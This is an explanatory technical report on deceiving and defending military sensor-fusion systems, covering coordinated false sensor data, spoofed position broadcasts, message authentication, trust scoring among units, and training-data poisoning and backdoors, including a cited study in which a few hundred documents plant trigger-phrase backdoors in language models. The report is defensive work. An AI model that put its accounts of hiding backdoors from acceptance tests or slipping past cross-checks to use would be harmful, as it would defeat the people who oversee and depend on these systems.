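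The half limit has been a standard result for more than a decade. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) derives it slightly differently and calls it a fundamental limitation. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that a system can recover the state "under proper conditions" even when more than half of its sensors are false. One of the paper's two methods computes the state from many subsets of the sensors and looks for an answer that recurs. True readings lead to the same answer, whereas unrelated false ones usually do not.

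This works against a careless adversary. With readings of 8,000, 8,000, 8,500 and 8,700 m, the repeated value is the true one. But an adversary who controls two sensors can make both report 8,500 m, leaving two repeated values. The original limit accounts for coordinated false readings, so Liu's method doesn't overturn it. The model also leaves out measurement noise, which means that even uncompromised sensors would rarely give identical readings in practice.

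For a buyer, the number of separate means of deception an attacker would need is a more useful measure than the number of sensors. If one repeater can deceive all three radars of the same type, a majority vote among them gives no protection against that repeater.

### A test of camera-radar fusion

The theorem describes the best that any system could achieve. Trained fusion models are not guaranteed to reach it, and tests show that they can depend heavily on one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, published in October 2026, tested five models on the nuScenes driving data. Two detect objects and three estimate distances across the camera image.

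The researchers manipulated one sensor at a time. They applied three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens to the camera images. For the radar, they falsified distances, added false points or removed real ones. The table compares strong vertical motion blur with the addition of half as many false radar points as real ones.

| Model and measure | Camera blurred | False radar points added |
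|---|---|---|
| CRN, detection score (higher is better) | 0.473 to 0.354 (25% worse) | 0.575 to 0.537 (7% worse) |
| RADIANT, detection score (higher is better) | 0.363 to 0.272 (25% worse) | 0.380 to 0.372 (2% worse) |
| Cam&mmWave, average distance error (lower is better) | 2.04 to 10.42 (five times as large) | 2.04 to 2.07 (2% worse) |

The two detectors started from different scores in the camera and radar tests, and the study does not explain why, so only the relative changes are comparable. But adding 10% of false radar points slightly raised both detectors' scores, which suggests that changes of one or two per cent mean little.

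The 25% figure probably understates how much the blur degraded the front camera. The researchers altered only that camera's images, and the cars that recorded nuScenes carried six cameras. Several quite different kinds of strong blur all lowered CRN's score to about 0.353 and RADIANT's to about 0.271. Most likely, the front camera had become nearly useless and the remaining score came from the other directions.

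The study attributes the asymmetry to the way these models use radar. A car's radar supplies relatively few points compared with the dense image from its camera. The detectors typically find possible objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match one of them. They also give less weight to points with low confidence. This filters out most false points before they can affect the result.

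With this filtering, as with CenterFusion, radar may not reveal an object that a printed pattern or glare hides from the camera. A design that resists false radar data in this way loses some of the protection radar could offer against false images.

Air defence usually starts with radar, which detects the drone at long range, opens the track and points the camera. At that range, the image shows too little detail to rule out a false echo. A radar-led system could well be more sensitive to false radar data than to blur, and the car models' greater sensitivity to blur is no reason to expect otherwise.

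The manipulations were also crude and hard to compare in strength. For example, it is unclear whether adding 50% more radar points is as severe an attack as a heavy blur. The study describes the false points only as extra points and mentions no attempt to create a particular false object or to shift a track gradually, as range pull-off does. It also excludes simultaneous attacks on both sensors. The results are good evidence that fusion can fail when one sensor does, but they don't measure how well fusion resists skilled deception.

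### Attacks on several sensors at once

Few researchers have studied attacks on systems that combine sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven involved attacks on a system that fuses sensors, and in some of those the attack deceived a single sensor. Fifteen of the 48 studies included real-world tests.

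Sixteen studies proposed fusion as a defence, but Khan and colleagues found that authors often gave no evidence that it would stop the attack they had just demonstrated. This is partly because few research groups have the synchronised equipment and the knowledge of radar or laser signals, machine learning and vehicle engineering needed to attack several sensors at once. The shortage of successful joint attacks in the literature is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are difficult for a well-funded military.

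One attack in the review, the "frustum attack", closely resembles the false range in the running example. It targets lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The adversary adds false lidar points within the wedge of space that an object occupies in the camera's view. These points lie along the camera's line of sight, so the lidar data remain consistent with the image. Although the adversary deceives only the lidar, the camera does not reveal the false distance because it does not measure distance directly. Li and colleagues report that lidar deception defeated all eight perception algorithms in one test, including some that fused lidar with a camera.

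A single physical object can also interfere with several sensors at once, and both surveys describe an experiment with objects designed to do this to camera, lidar and radar. Such an object breaks the second condition for independence, because one act fools all three sensors. The adversary does not need to synchronise separate transmitters, and the false readings come from the same place.

Khan and colleagues also simulated a joint attack on camera and lidar by pasting a pedestrian into a camera image and adding a matching cluster of lidar points at the same position. The detection model reported the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car in the scene with a confidence of 0.43. The two scores are not directly comparable because the objects differed in type and distance.

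The simulation illustrates how a joint deception could work, but it is poor evidence of how often one would succeed. The researchers altered recorded data and did not test whether an adversary could produce the same signals outdoors, where sunlight, dust and the filters in car cameras would interfere. They estimate that the real signals would have to be synchronised to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. They also call their model, PointPillars, a fusion model, but its designers originally built it for lidar points alone, so the pasted image may have contributed little.

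### Cross-checks at sea

The most direct evidence for combining sensors comes from ships. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) used recordings from an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth, England. The vessel had a camera, a radar and a receiver for AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and size. AIS messages carry no proof of origin, so they are easy to forge.

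A separate image model looked for ships in the display from each source. Software then checked whether the other sources had a matching contact, whether the positions agreed, and whether details such as size were consistent. For example, a message that announces an oil tanker should not match a radar echo the size of a buoy. Each check added a fixed amount to a contact's confidence score if the contact passed and subtracted the same amount if it failed. The software kept suspicious contacts but showed the operator a lower score for them.

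Walter and colleagues measured the "loss", the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the truth. The correct confidence for a contact that does not exist is zero.

| Attack | Average confidence in false contacts, without checks | With checks | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes spread over the image | 69% | 54% | 35% |
| Patches that fool the camera model | 50% | 0% | 100% |
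| One false AIS or radar contact | 71% | 0% | 100% |
| Three false contacts | 80% | 69% | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 78% | 64% | 29% |

The cross-checks between sensors worked perfectly when only one sensor reported a false contact. A patch that fools the camera creates no radar echo or AIS message to support the sighting. Retraining the camera model on such patches reduced the loss by only 22%. When the attack instead made small changes across the image, compressing the image reduced the loss by 61%, more than the cross-checks did.

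With three or five false contacts, most of the protection disappeared. Walter and colleagues suggest that extra contacts give the checks more information, but that explanation fits the results poorly, since average confidence in false contacts rose from 0% with one contact to 69% with three. More likely, false AIS and radar contacts began to support one another, which a lone false contact can't do. The test with several contacts is also closer to what an adversary would try.

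Before adding its full set of checks, the team found that an attacker could fool a basic fusion system by combining well-placed false AIS messages with a small real object, such as a buoy, that showed up on camera and radar. The size check is a sensible response, but an object of the right size would pass it. The team assumes that radar is very hard to deceive and that a full-sized dummy ship would be impractical. Neither assumption is safe in air defence, where radar repeaters and cheap decoys are established threats.

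In 300 scenes without an attack, the checks improved average performance, cutting the loss by about 30%. But the errors were more widely spread, so some real contacts probably received worse scores than they would have without the checks. This matters for drones, because a small one may be visible to a camera while hills or clutter hide it from the radar. Reducing confidence in that detection to zero would be a serious mistake. The checks also nearly tripled the average processing time, from about 0.1 to 0.28 seconds, in software the team had not yet optimised.

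### When the false data agree

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that control machines, lists cross-checks between views among the main sensor-level defences, alongside redundant sensors, filtering over time, authentication of signals and physical shielding. The October 2026 camera-radar study proposes a simple way to measure disagreement about range:

disagreement = difference between the two ranges / sum of their uncertainties

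In the running example, the radar gives 8,500 m with an uncertainty of 20 m. The two cameras' lines of sight cross at 8,000 m, with an uncertainty of about 80 m. The disagreement is 500 / (20 + 80) = 5, so the difference is five times the sum of the two uncertainties.

The software has to make this comparison before it merges the ranges. Ordinary fusion weights each range by its stated precision, so the radar would get 16 times the weight of the cameras. The merged range would be 8,471 m, with a stated uncertainty of 19 m. Adding two untampered cameras would move the false range by only 29 m and slightly reduce its stated uncertainty.

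A large disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is responsible. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* suggests comparing each sensor with a prediction from earlier data and treating the one that departs from it as more likely to be at fault. The study did not test this or the rest of its proposed defence. The comparison could help with a sudden jump, but it would give the wrong answer in a slow range pull-off. If the fused track has already followed the false echo for several seconds, the radar will match the prediction and B's untampered camera will look like the faulty sensor.

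Until the crew knows why the two ranges differ, the safest display is probably one that shows both and ranks the drone by the earlier arrival time. At 50 m/s, the drone would arrive in 160 seconds from 8 km or 170 seconds from 8.5 km. Automatically picking one range or averaging the two would hide the disagreement.

Consistency checks cannot detect false data that agree. If an adversary shifts the radar range to 8.5 km and changes B's reported bearing to 13.2 degrees, the disagreement falls to zero. A decoy produces agreement without this coordination because it is a real object.

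Checking sensors against each other can make a false contact more credible if the system raises its confidence when they agree. Suppose a false contact starts at 60% confidence and each of three checks adds or subtracts 10 percentage points, as in the maritime design but with invented values. A lone false contact that fails all three checks drops to 30%, but a coordinated one that passes all three rises to 90%, higher than the 60% it would have had without checks. Designers can limit this effect by adding less confidence when the agreeing sensors share a weakness, and none when the second sensor does not measure the disputed quantity.

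An adversary can also exploit the check by creating disagreement. If the radar's range is correct and someone alters the bearing B reports, the software may give the radar's data less weight or issue so many warnings that the crew ignores them. The comparison between vehicles therefore protects the picture only as far as the crew can trust B's reports.

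## Protecting messages between sensors, vehicles and command posts

Vehicle B sends the bearing it measured to vehicle A by radio. A's crew can use it to check their radar only if they know that B sent it, that nobody changed it on the way, and how old it is. Cryptography can show who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, and a time stamp can show its age, but neither can show that B measured the bearing correctly.

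Suppose B sends this report, which is invented like the rest of the example:

- sender: B
- report number: 412
- time: 10:15:30
- B's position: 2,000 m east of A
- bearing to target: 14.0 degrees west of north
- label: fixed-wing drone

Together with A's own bearing of due north, the report puts the drone 8,000 m from A. An adversary can spoil it in six ways:

- **Alteration.** The adversary changes the bearing on its way to A, which moves the point where the two lines of sight cross.
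- **Invention.** The adversary sends a report in B's name about a drone that does not exist.
- **Replay.** The adversary records report 412 and sends it again a minute later. The drone is now 5 km away, but the old bearing still puts it at 8 km.
- **Delay.** The adversary holds back each of B's reports for ten seconds, so they always show the drone 500 m further out than it is.
- **Deletion.** The report never arrives, and A loses its view from the side.
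- **False position or time.** The adversary misleads B's navigation or clock before B writes the report. A correct bearing then starts from the wrong place or carries the wrong time.

### Aircraft and ships without authentication

Civil aircraft and ships have broadcast unprotected position reports for years and provide the best public evidence of what can go wrong. Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and velocity over a system called ADS-B. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), the messages are plain text without authentication, and researchers have shown that inexpensive radios can add false aircraft, change identities and flood the channel. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013) points out that a sender can deny having sent a false message, since nobody can prove where it came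 from.

Slow changes are harder to notice than missing messages. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) does not test message deletion because deletion leaves obvious gaps in an aircraft's track. It focuses on invented and altered messages, including gradual changes to altitude or position that resemble range pull-off in radar. However, a gap is a useful warning only where gaps are rare. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* reports that a tracking company counted 266,119 gaps in ships' AIS broadcasts between January and May 2026, about one in eight of which lasted more than a week.

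Much of the recent trouble has come from real ships and aircraft unintentionally broadcasting false positions. ADS-B and AIS both take the position from satellite navigation. A transmitter on the ground can drown out the weak satellite signals with imitations, which is called spoofing. Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that the false position then passes into the ship's AIS broadcast and misleads everyone who receives it.

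In May 2026, a Royal Air Force aircraft carrying the British defence secretary was flying over Estonia when its transponder suddenly reported a position 300 km away. It appeared to be over a lake near St Petersburg, moving at 11 km/h, according to a BBC investigation published in El Mostrador as *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026). More than 100 airliners in the area also broadcast wrong positions that day. Signing the messages would not have prevented this, because the aircraft themselves sent the wrong positions.

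A plausibility check catches some of these errors. During an hour of interference near Los Angeles in January 2026, one container ship's broadcasts implied an impossible speed of more than 100 knots. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that the US Coast Guard identified GPS testing as the likely cause. False tracks off the United Arab Emirates in March were more believable because they ran in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking service MarineTraffic exposed them by comparing the tracks with the ships' reported headings.

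There is less public evidence of forged messages in real traffic, but that may be partly because people rarely look for them. *About aircraft communications, geopositioning, and AI privacy* (Sandvik, 2026) quotes a September 2026 US government audit, which found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "may not have sufficient information" to identify and respond to such threats.

Networks that carry sensor data can have the same gap. ASTERIX is a family of formats for exchanging radar data, and its radar video format has become a common standard. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022) notes that ASTERIX includes neither authentication nor encryption, so the surrounding network must provide both. *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (2017), a study of the data cable that links components in many military aircraft,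 lists data corrupted in transit separately from false data that enters through a sensor. Authenticating each message would stop only the corruption in transit.

### Protecting report 412

The basic tool is a message authentication code. The computers in A and B hold the same secret key. B's computer feeds the key and the whole report into a fixed mathematical function F and attaches the result:

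code = F(key, sender, number, time, position, bearing, label)

A's computer recalculates the code from the report it received and compares it with the code that was sent. If someone has changed the bearing from 14.0 to 10.0, the two codes differ. An attacker without the key can only guess the right code. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion values, so at 100 guesses a second the first success would take 16 months on average. Many systems use 128-bit codes, which are impractical to guess.

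If 40 vehicles share one key for message authentication codes, a correct code proves only that one of the 40 sent the report. A digital signature shows which one, because each vehicle signs with its own private key, which never leaves the vehicle. The others check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

Neither method stops a replay, because the recorded report carries a valid code. To stop replays, A's computer stores the highest report number it has accepted from B and rejects a second report numbered 412. B has to keep its latest number through a restart, or A would reject its new reports as replays.

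A delayed report still has a number the receiver hasn't seen before, so only the time stamp reveals the delay. If report 412 is stamped 10:15:30 and arrives at 10:15:40, vehicle A's tracker can allow for ten seconds of movement or reject the report as too old. This works only if the two vehicles' clocks agree.

Deletion is different because a missing report can't be checked. If report 413 follows 411, A's computer can detect that 412 is missing. If B's reports stop altogether, A needs to know when to expect them. For example, if B reports every second, the display could show "B not reporting" after three seconds without a report.

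| Manipulation | Code or signature | Report number | Time stamp | Further protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bearing | Catches it | No help | No help | None |
| Invented report | Catches it | No help | No help | None |
| Replay | No help | Catches it | Catches old copies | None |
| Delay | No help | No help | Catches it | Clocks that agree |
| Deletion | No help | Catches it when the next report arrives | No help | A reporting schedule |
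| False position or time from B | No help | No help | May reveal a wrong clock | A second source of position and time |

The code must cover the number and the time stamp. Otherwise an attacker could simply give an old report a new number and time.

All of this depends on getting the right keys to the right units. Typically, a central authority issues each unit a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to that unit until a given date. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a similar proposal for aircraft, which would add authentication codes to ADS-B and have the FAA and its European counterpart Eurocontrol distribute the keys.

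When a code is wrong, A's computer should keep the report out of the track and record the failure, but it should not block B, because an adversary could then silence B by sending invalid messages in its name. An expired key or a software fault can also cause the failure, so "B: unverified report" is a better warning than "B under attack". The crew can then call B by voice radio.

### IFF, Link 16, satellite navigation and vehicle networks

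NATO's current secure IFF mode, Mode 5, encrypts both the question and the reply. An aircraft without the current key cannot give a valid reply, and because the coding also depends on the time, a recorded reply soon becomes useless. Mode 5 can also carry the aircraft's position. The encryption makes it very hard for an enemy to pose as a friend, but it does not prevent replies from being lost because of faulty equipment, as they were on the Gettysburg.

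Link 16 divides each second into 128 time slots and allots them to the units in the network. According to public descriptions, it encrypts messages and also uses a secret key to determine how the signal hops between frequencies. A radio without the keys cannot read the messages or join the network, and a recorded signal replayed later no longer matches the hopping pattern.

Civil satellite navigation needs another method, because a secret key shared by millions of receivers would not stay secret. A satellite in Galileo, the European Union's system, sends its navigation data with an authentication code and releases the key for that code about 30 seconds later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain whose starting point the operator has signed, then uses the key to check the code. By the time a forger learns the key, receivers no longer accept new messages that use it. This authentication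 service has been operational since July 2025.

Galileo's code protects the data a satellite transmits, such as its orbit and the time, but someone who records and rebroadcasts authentic signals can still change when they arrive. A receiver uses that timing to work out its distance from each satellite. Vehicles therefore need an independent check, such as an inertial system, which tracks movement from acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. Armed forces also use encrypted satellite signals that are much harder to imitate, such as GPS M-code.

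The NATO Generic Vehicle Architecture (NGVA) sets common rules for exchanging data between sensors, computers and displays inside an armoured vehicle. One of the standard's seven volumes defines the content of the messages (NATO, 2023). *DDS in GVA and NGVA*, by Brouwer and Ota, explains that the architecture delivers these messages using the Data Distribution Service (DDS), which is middleware, or software that passes data between programs.

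DDS has a security extension. According to Tingey, writing for a supplier, it requires programs to prove their identity before they join and to have separate permission to read or write each type of data. It can also encrypt messages and protect them against alteration. With suitable permissions, a compromised display could read tracks but not publish false ones. These features are configurable, so a vehicle can follow NATO's message definitions without using them. Ota (2019) developed the standard's procedure for verifying compliance, and a buyer should check that the tests also cover the security settings.

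### What the protection costs

Message size is usually a bigger constraint on authenticating messages than computing time. A modern processor can check a signature in less than a millisecond, during which a drone moves less than 5 cm. But an ADS-B message has room for only 56 bits of data, so a common 512-bit signature would take up ten messages by itself. In larger reports, the signature is a smaller share of the total. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) uses a format for drones in which a report with one track takes 3,448 bits. A 128-bit authentication code would add about 4% to that, and a 512-bit signature about 15%.

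Old equipment is harder to protect. Researchers have designed shorter signatures for ADS-B, but *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) warns that these would require changes to the protocol, existing aircraft and air traffic control systems. A military network can put a gateway computer next to an old radar to sign its data, but data altered between the radar and the gateway still receives a valid signature.

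Keys also get lost or expire. A vehicle whose key expires during an operation may go on sending accurate reports that nobody can verify. Discarding them would waste good information, so the system could show them to the crew marked as unverified.

If the enemy captures a vehicle with its keys, other units will accept messages signed with those keys until they learn of the loss. If all units share one key, every unit then needs a new one. If each vehicle has its own signing key, the authority only has to cancel the captured vehicle's certificate, but a unit out of radio contact will go on trusting it. Short-lived keys limit the damage, but they also make it more likely that friendly vehicles will run out of valid keys.

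Allies may have no keys. A liaison post can receive their tracks and sign them before passing them on, but that signature shows only that the post sent the tracks, not that they came from the allied radar. Each forwarded track should therefore include a record of its origin. Otherwise A's own track could travel through the allied network, return under another name and look like independent confirmation. Hallyburton and Pajic call this double counting "rumor propagation".

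Finally, checking time stamps makes the network depend on its clocks. ConsumerAffairs' *Bogus GPS data leading airliners astray* describes an airliner that received false satellite signals, which moved its clock several years ahead and cut it off from encrypted communications. An adversary who shifts B's clock could similarly make A reject all of B's accurate reports. B needs a clock that keeps time without satellites and rejects sudden jumps.

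### When a genuine unit sends false tracks

On 27 August 2026, the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop appeared near the Bosporus and about 800 km away at the same time. Analysts quoted in FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) consider this part of a deliberate effort by such tankers to evade sanctions and drone attacks. If a ship's own crew falsifies its position, a signature only proves that the false report came from that ship. A captured or hacked military vehicle could likewise send false reports with valid signatures. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) concludes that cryptography prevents forgery only as long as the drones holding the keys are trustworthy.

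The remaining defence is to compare units with each other. Hallyburton and Pajic (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Trust in Collaborative Multi-Agent Autonomy*, found that even a few compromised units can defeat the usual test of whether a track is real. Their remedy is a trust score for each unit. Software works out what a unit should be able to see from its position, compares this with what it reports, and counts agreements and disagreements with the other units. In its simplest form:

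trust = (1 + agreements) / (2 + agreements + disagreements)

A new unit's trust score starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 after eight agreements. If each disagreement counts four times, one disagreement then lowers the score to 0.64, so a unit loses trust faster than it gains it. The fusion software gives less weight to data from units with low scores.

In a 2025 study, Hallyburton and Pajic simulated 25 drones that observed objects on the ground and shared their tracks. When some drones began to report false objects, the share of reported objects that were real fell, then returned to its earlier level as the software identified the false sources. The method worked less well when few drones watched the same area or when the software had incorrect initial trust settings for the drones. It could not detect a false object in a place that only the compromised drone could see.

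*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a later version. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since put it through a tougher independent test, alongside their own method, SABER, in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*. In simulated driving scenes with three to five connected cars, one car hid a real object or invented a false one for ten frames and reported everything else correctly. The table gives the results when the cars shared finished detections, which is closest to how military data links work.

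| Method and attack | Attackers flagged | Honest cars flagged during the attack | Cars wrongly flagged before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, one object hidden | 97.2% | 14.5% | 22.8% |
| MATE, one object invented | 11.4% | 10.1% | 22.3% |
| SABER, one object hidden | 90.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| SABER, one object invented | 100% | 5.6% | 0.6% |

MATE flagged cars that reported an invented object only slightly more often than it flagged honest cars. One reason is that correct reports about other objects dilute the evidence. Suppose B reports 20 real objects and the same invented object every second for ten seconds. With 200 agreements and 10 disagreements, its trust is 201/212, or 0.95. An honest unit that makes one random error a second, each about a different object, gets the same score.

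SABER keeps a separate score for each object on which a unit repeatedly disagrees with the others, and the lowest score limits the unit's overall trust. In the invented example, B's score for the false object is 1/12, or 0.08, while the honest unit's lowest score is 10/12, or 0.83. SABER also excludes a unit's own reports when it checks whether that unit is right. When Liu and colleagues included those reports and left the alarm threshold unchanged, SABER no longer caught any of the cars that invented an object.

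Making MATE stricter did not solve the problem. With disagreements counting four times as much as before, it caught 36% of the cars that reported a nonexistent object but also flagged 32% of the honest ones. Liu and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds and were comparing MATE with their own rival method. But MATE separated these attackers from honest cars little better than chance at any threshold, so the weakness is probably real.

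SABER may miss an attack that lasts only one or two frames, because the attack can end before enough evidence builds up. An attacker can also spread the evidence thinly by switching between objects. Liu and colleagues assumed a single attacker and left out cars that falsely claim an object is outside their view. If only one honest unit can see the disputed object, SABER may be unable to identify whether that unit or the attacker is wrong. Vehicles A and B are in that position whenever no third unit can see the drone.

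The results may also be worse in air defence. Most honest errors in the driving data concerned objects more than 50 m away, so SABER avoids false alarms by collecting detailed evidence only on objects near at least one of the cars, but air-defence crews care most about distant objects. If a hill hides a low-flying drone from A and the software doesn't know about the hill, B loses trust even though its warning was correct. And when false satellite signals mislead many units at once, as they did over Estonia, the units with wrong positions may agree with each other and outvote the one that is right.

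A low score is therefore a reason to check B's tracks again, preferably with a third sensor, and not to delete them. The score also doesn't identify the cause, which may be a misaligned camera, a false satellite position or altered software. A technician has to examine B's computer to find out whether someone has tampered with the software.

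## Tampering with the model, its training data and its computer

If someone tampered with vehicle B's image model before the manufacturer approved it, B's labels can be wrong even when the camera is aligned, the position is correct and the software is exactly as the manufacturer delivered it. A technician who examines B after a string of false reports may find all three in order.

Training uses a set of labelled images to set a model's weights, which determine the label the model gives each new image. Data poisoning means altering the training images or their labels so that training produces different weights. Model poisoning means changing the weights directly. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that leaves the model's behaviour normal until a trigger appears in its input. The trigger is a feature the attacker chose beforehand, such as a painted marking.

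An adversarial example, as described earlier, leaves the model unchanged. In symbols:

- adversarial example: f(x + pattern, w) is wrong, although nobody has touched w
- backdoor: f(x, w′) is right for ordinary images, but f(x + trigger, w′) is wrong

An attacker who uses an adversarial example has to find a pattern that works on the model. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose almost any marking as the trigger, but has to tamper with the model or its training data before the model reaches the vehicle.

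### How a backdoored model passes its test

The invented single-layer model from the discussion of camera images gave a drone a score of 2, or 88% confidence. Suppose the model has another input, which is 1 if the drone has a white triangle on its wing and 0 otherwise, and poisoned training has given this input a weight of −6. Scores for drones without the triangle don't change, but adding the triangle to this drone lowers its score to −4 and the confidence to 2%. Real models have no separate input for triangles, but their inner layers learn to detect such shapes.

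The poisoned data can be a small part of the training set. If 50 of 10,000 training images show drones with triangles and are labelled "bird", the triangle distinguishes them from the correctly labelled drones, so training gives it a large weight.

Suppose inspectors test a clean model and a backdoored one on 1,000 ordinary drone images. The clean model gets 960 right and the backdoored one 958, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The inspectors then add a triangle to every image, and the clean model gets 957 right and the backdoored one 30. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the same two-part design, with a small white square as the trigger.

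Researchers can run the second test because they planted the trigger themselves, but an inspector does not know what trigger to look for. An 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares can form 2⁶⁴ patterns, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, concludes that testing against all possible triggers is intractable. It recommends making backdoors hard to plant and using monitors to catch attacks that degrade overall performance.

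### From the first image to the vehicle

Military developers increasingly start from public image collections and models that others have trained. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), another TNO study, states that working without them is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible.

Some public picture collections are lists of web addresses, not stored pictures. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at those addresses. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, estimates that an attacker can often buy enough of a collection to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. An inexpensive remedy is for the curator to record a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the picture does, and for the developer to discard any download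 that doesn't match.

Pictures of enemy drones are more likely to come from the armed forces and their contractors, where a dishonest employee could change the labels. A backdoor in a supplier's pretrained model may also carry over to the models built from it.

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when a computer loads the file. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries, reports that such files were still appearing on popular sharing sites in 2025 without security checks flagging them. File formats that hold only weights largely prevent this, but they do not stop backdoors, which are in the weights themselves.

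An attacker can still replace a finished model through a false update or during maintenance. Van Lier and colleagues list both routes, along with insiders at partner organisations and reverse engineering of captured or otherwise obtained hardware. Capturing a vehicle may give the enemy a copy of the model on which to compute adversarial examples, though it does not change the models in other vehicles.

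It is uncertain how likely such tampering is. The National Academies consider attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. They suggest that ordinary software and network intrusions may be the larger risk. Poisoning, however, requires access to the training data, which is often less well guarded than the model. NCSC-NZ cites joint reporting that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but does not name a case.

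### How much poisoned data it takes

Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small patch into some of the training pictures, relabelled those pictures as showing trucks, and trained two detectors on the result. Other researchers have planted backdoors with far less poisoned data:

- *CIS-BA* (2025) used an arrangement of ordinary objects as the trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead.
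- Parsons (2026), in *Mirage*, poisoned a model that finds objects in lidar data. Every label was correct, so an inspector who checked the labels would have found no errors.
- Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

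| Training data and model | Poisoned share | Effect of the trigger | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicle pictures, YOLOv10 | 20% | Wrong label in up to 10% of cases | Score falls from 95% to 88% |
| Military vehicle pictures, YOLOv10 | 30% | Wrong label in up to 39% of cases | Score falls from 95% to 80% |
| Military vehicle pictures, YOLOv3 | 40% | Wrong label in up to 52% of cases | Score falls from 94% to 72% |
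| Everyday scenes, YOLOv3 (umbrella) | About 0.9% | Success rate levels off from here | Stable |
| Lidar data, PointPillars | 0.5% | Wrong label in 73% of cases | Close to normal |
| Text, largest language model | 0.00016% (250 documents) | Gibberish | Normal |

The military result looks reassuring because any acceptance test would detect a fall from 94% to 72%. Liezenga and colleagues also found that the poisoned detectors often mislabelled ordinary pictures as trucks at a rate similar to, or higher than, the rate for pictures with the patch. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore probably came from general damage caused by wrong labels, not from a working backdoor.

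But comparing shares can be misleading when collections differ in size. Thirty per cent of 1,456 pictures is about 440, while 0.9% of 100,000 is 900. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. In their tests, 250 documents were enough to poison models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred were not enough for any of the models. If image models behave the same way, a large training set offers less protection than the percentages suggest. Nobody has shown that they do, and the military attack may have been weak for other reasons, such as its crude relabelling.

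The language-model result applies more directly to an AI adviser built on a language model, like the one planned for Hensoldt's MDOcore suite. In a second experiment, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German, but phrases that only resembled the trigger usually did not activate it. Testers may therefore miss a backdoor even if they try a phrase close to the trigger.

A trigger for cameras also has to work outdoors. *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained with digitally added triggers respond less well to physical ones. *DETOUR* (2026) trains with triggers of several sizes in several places and reports consistent results with a printable design. Distance limits these triggers, as it does adversarial patterns.

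There is less evidence for radar. A basic Kalman filter has no training data to poison, but a model that classifies radar echoes does. The closest experiment seems to be the one in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), which planted a backdoor in a model that recognises how a radio signal carries information. The paper reports that the backdoor strongly resisted the defences tried. This makes a radar backdoor plausible, but classifying a transmission is a different task from recognising an aircraft by its echo.

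Adding a camera may not protect against a lidar backdoor if one model processes the data from both sensors. *MOBA* (2025) extends such a backdoor to models that fuse lidar with camera images. The trigger appears only in the lidar data, and the model learns to respond to it even though the camera image is clean. A separate camera model with its own training data would not have learned this response, which is an argument for late fusion.

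### Records, lists and signatures

The earliest protection is a provenance record, which shows where each image came from, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. The NSA recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones unnoticed. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and training stops if the database fails its check. An image with a complete record can still be poisoned, because the record proves only its history. The ledger is most useful after someone discovers poisoned data, because it identifies everything else from the same source and every model trained on it.

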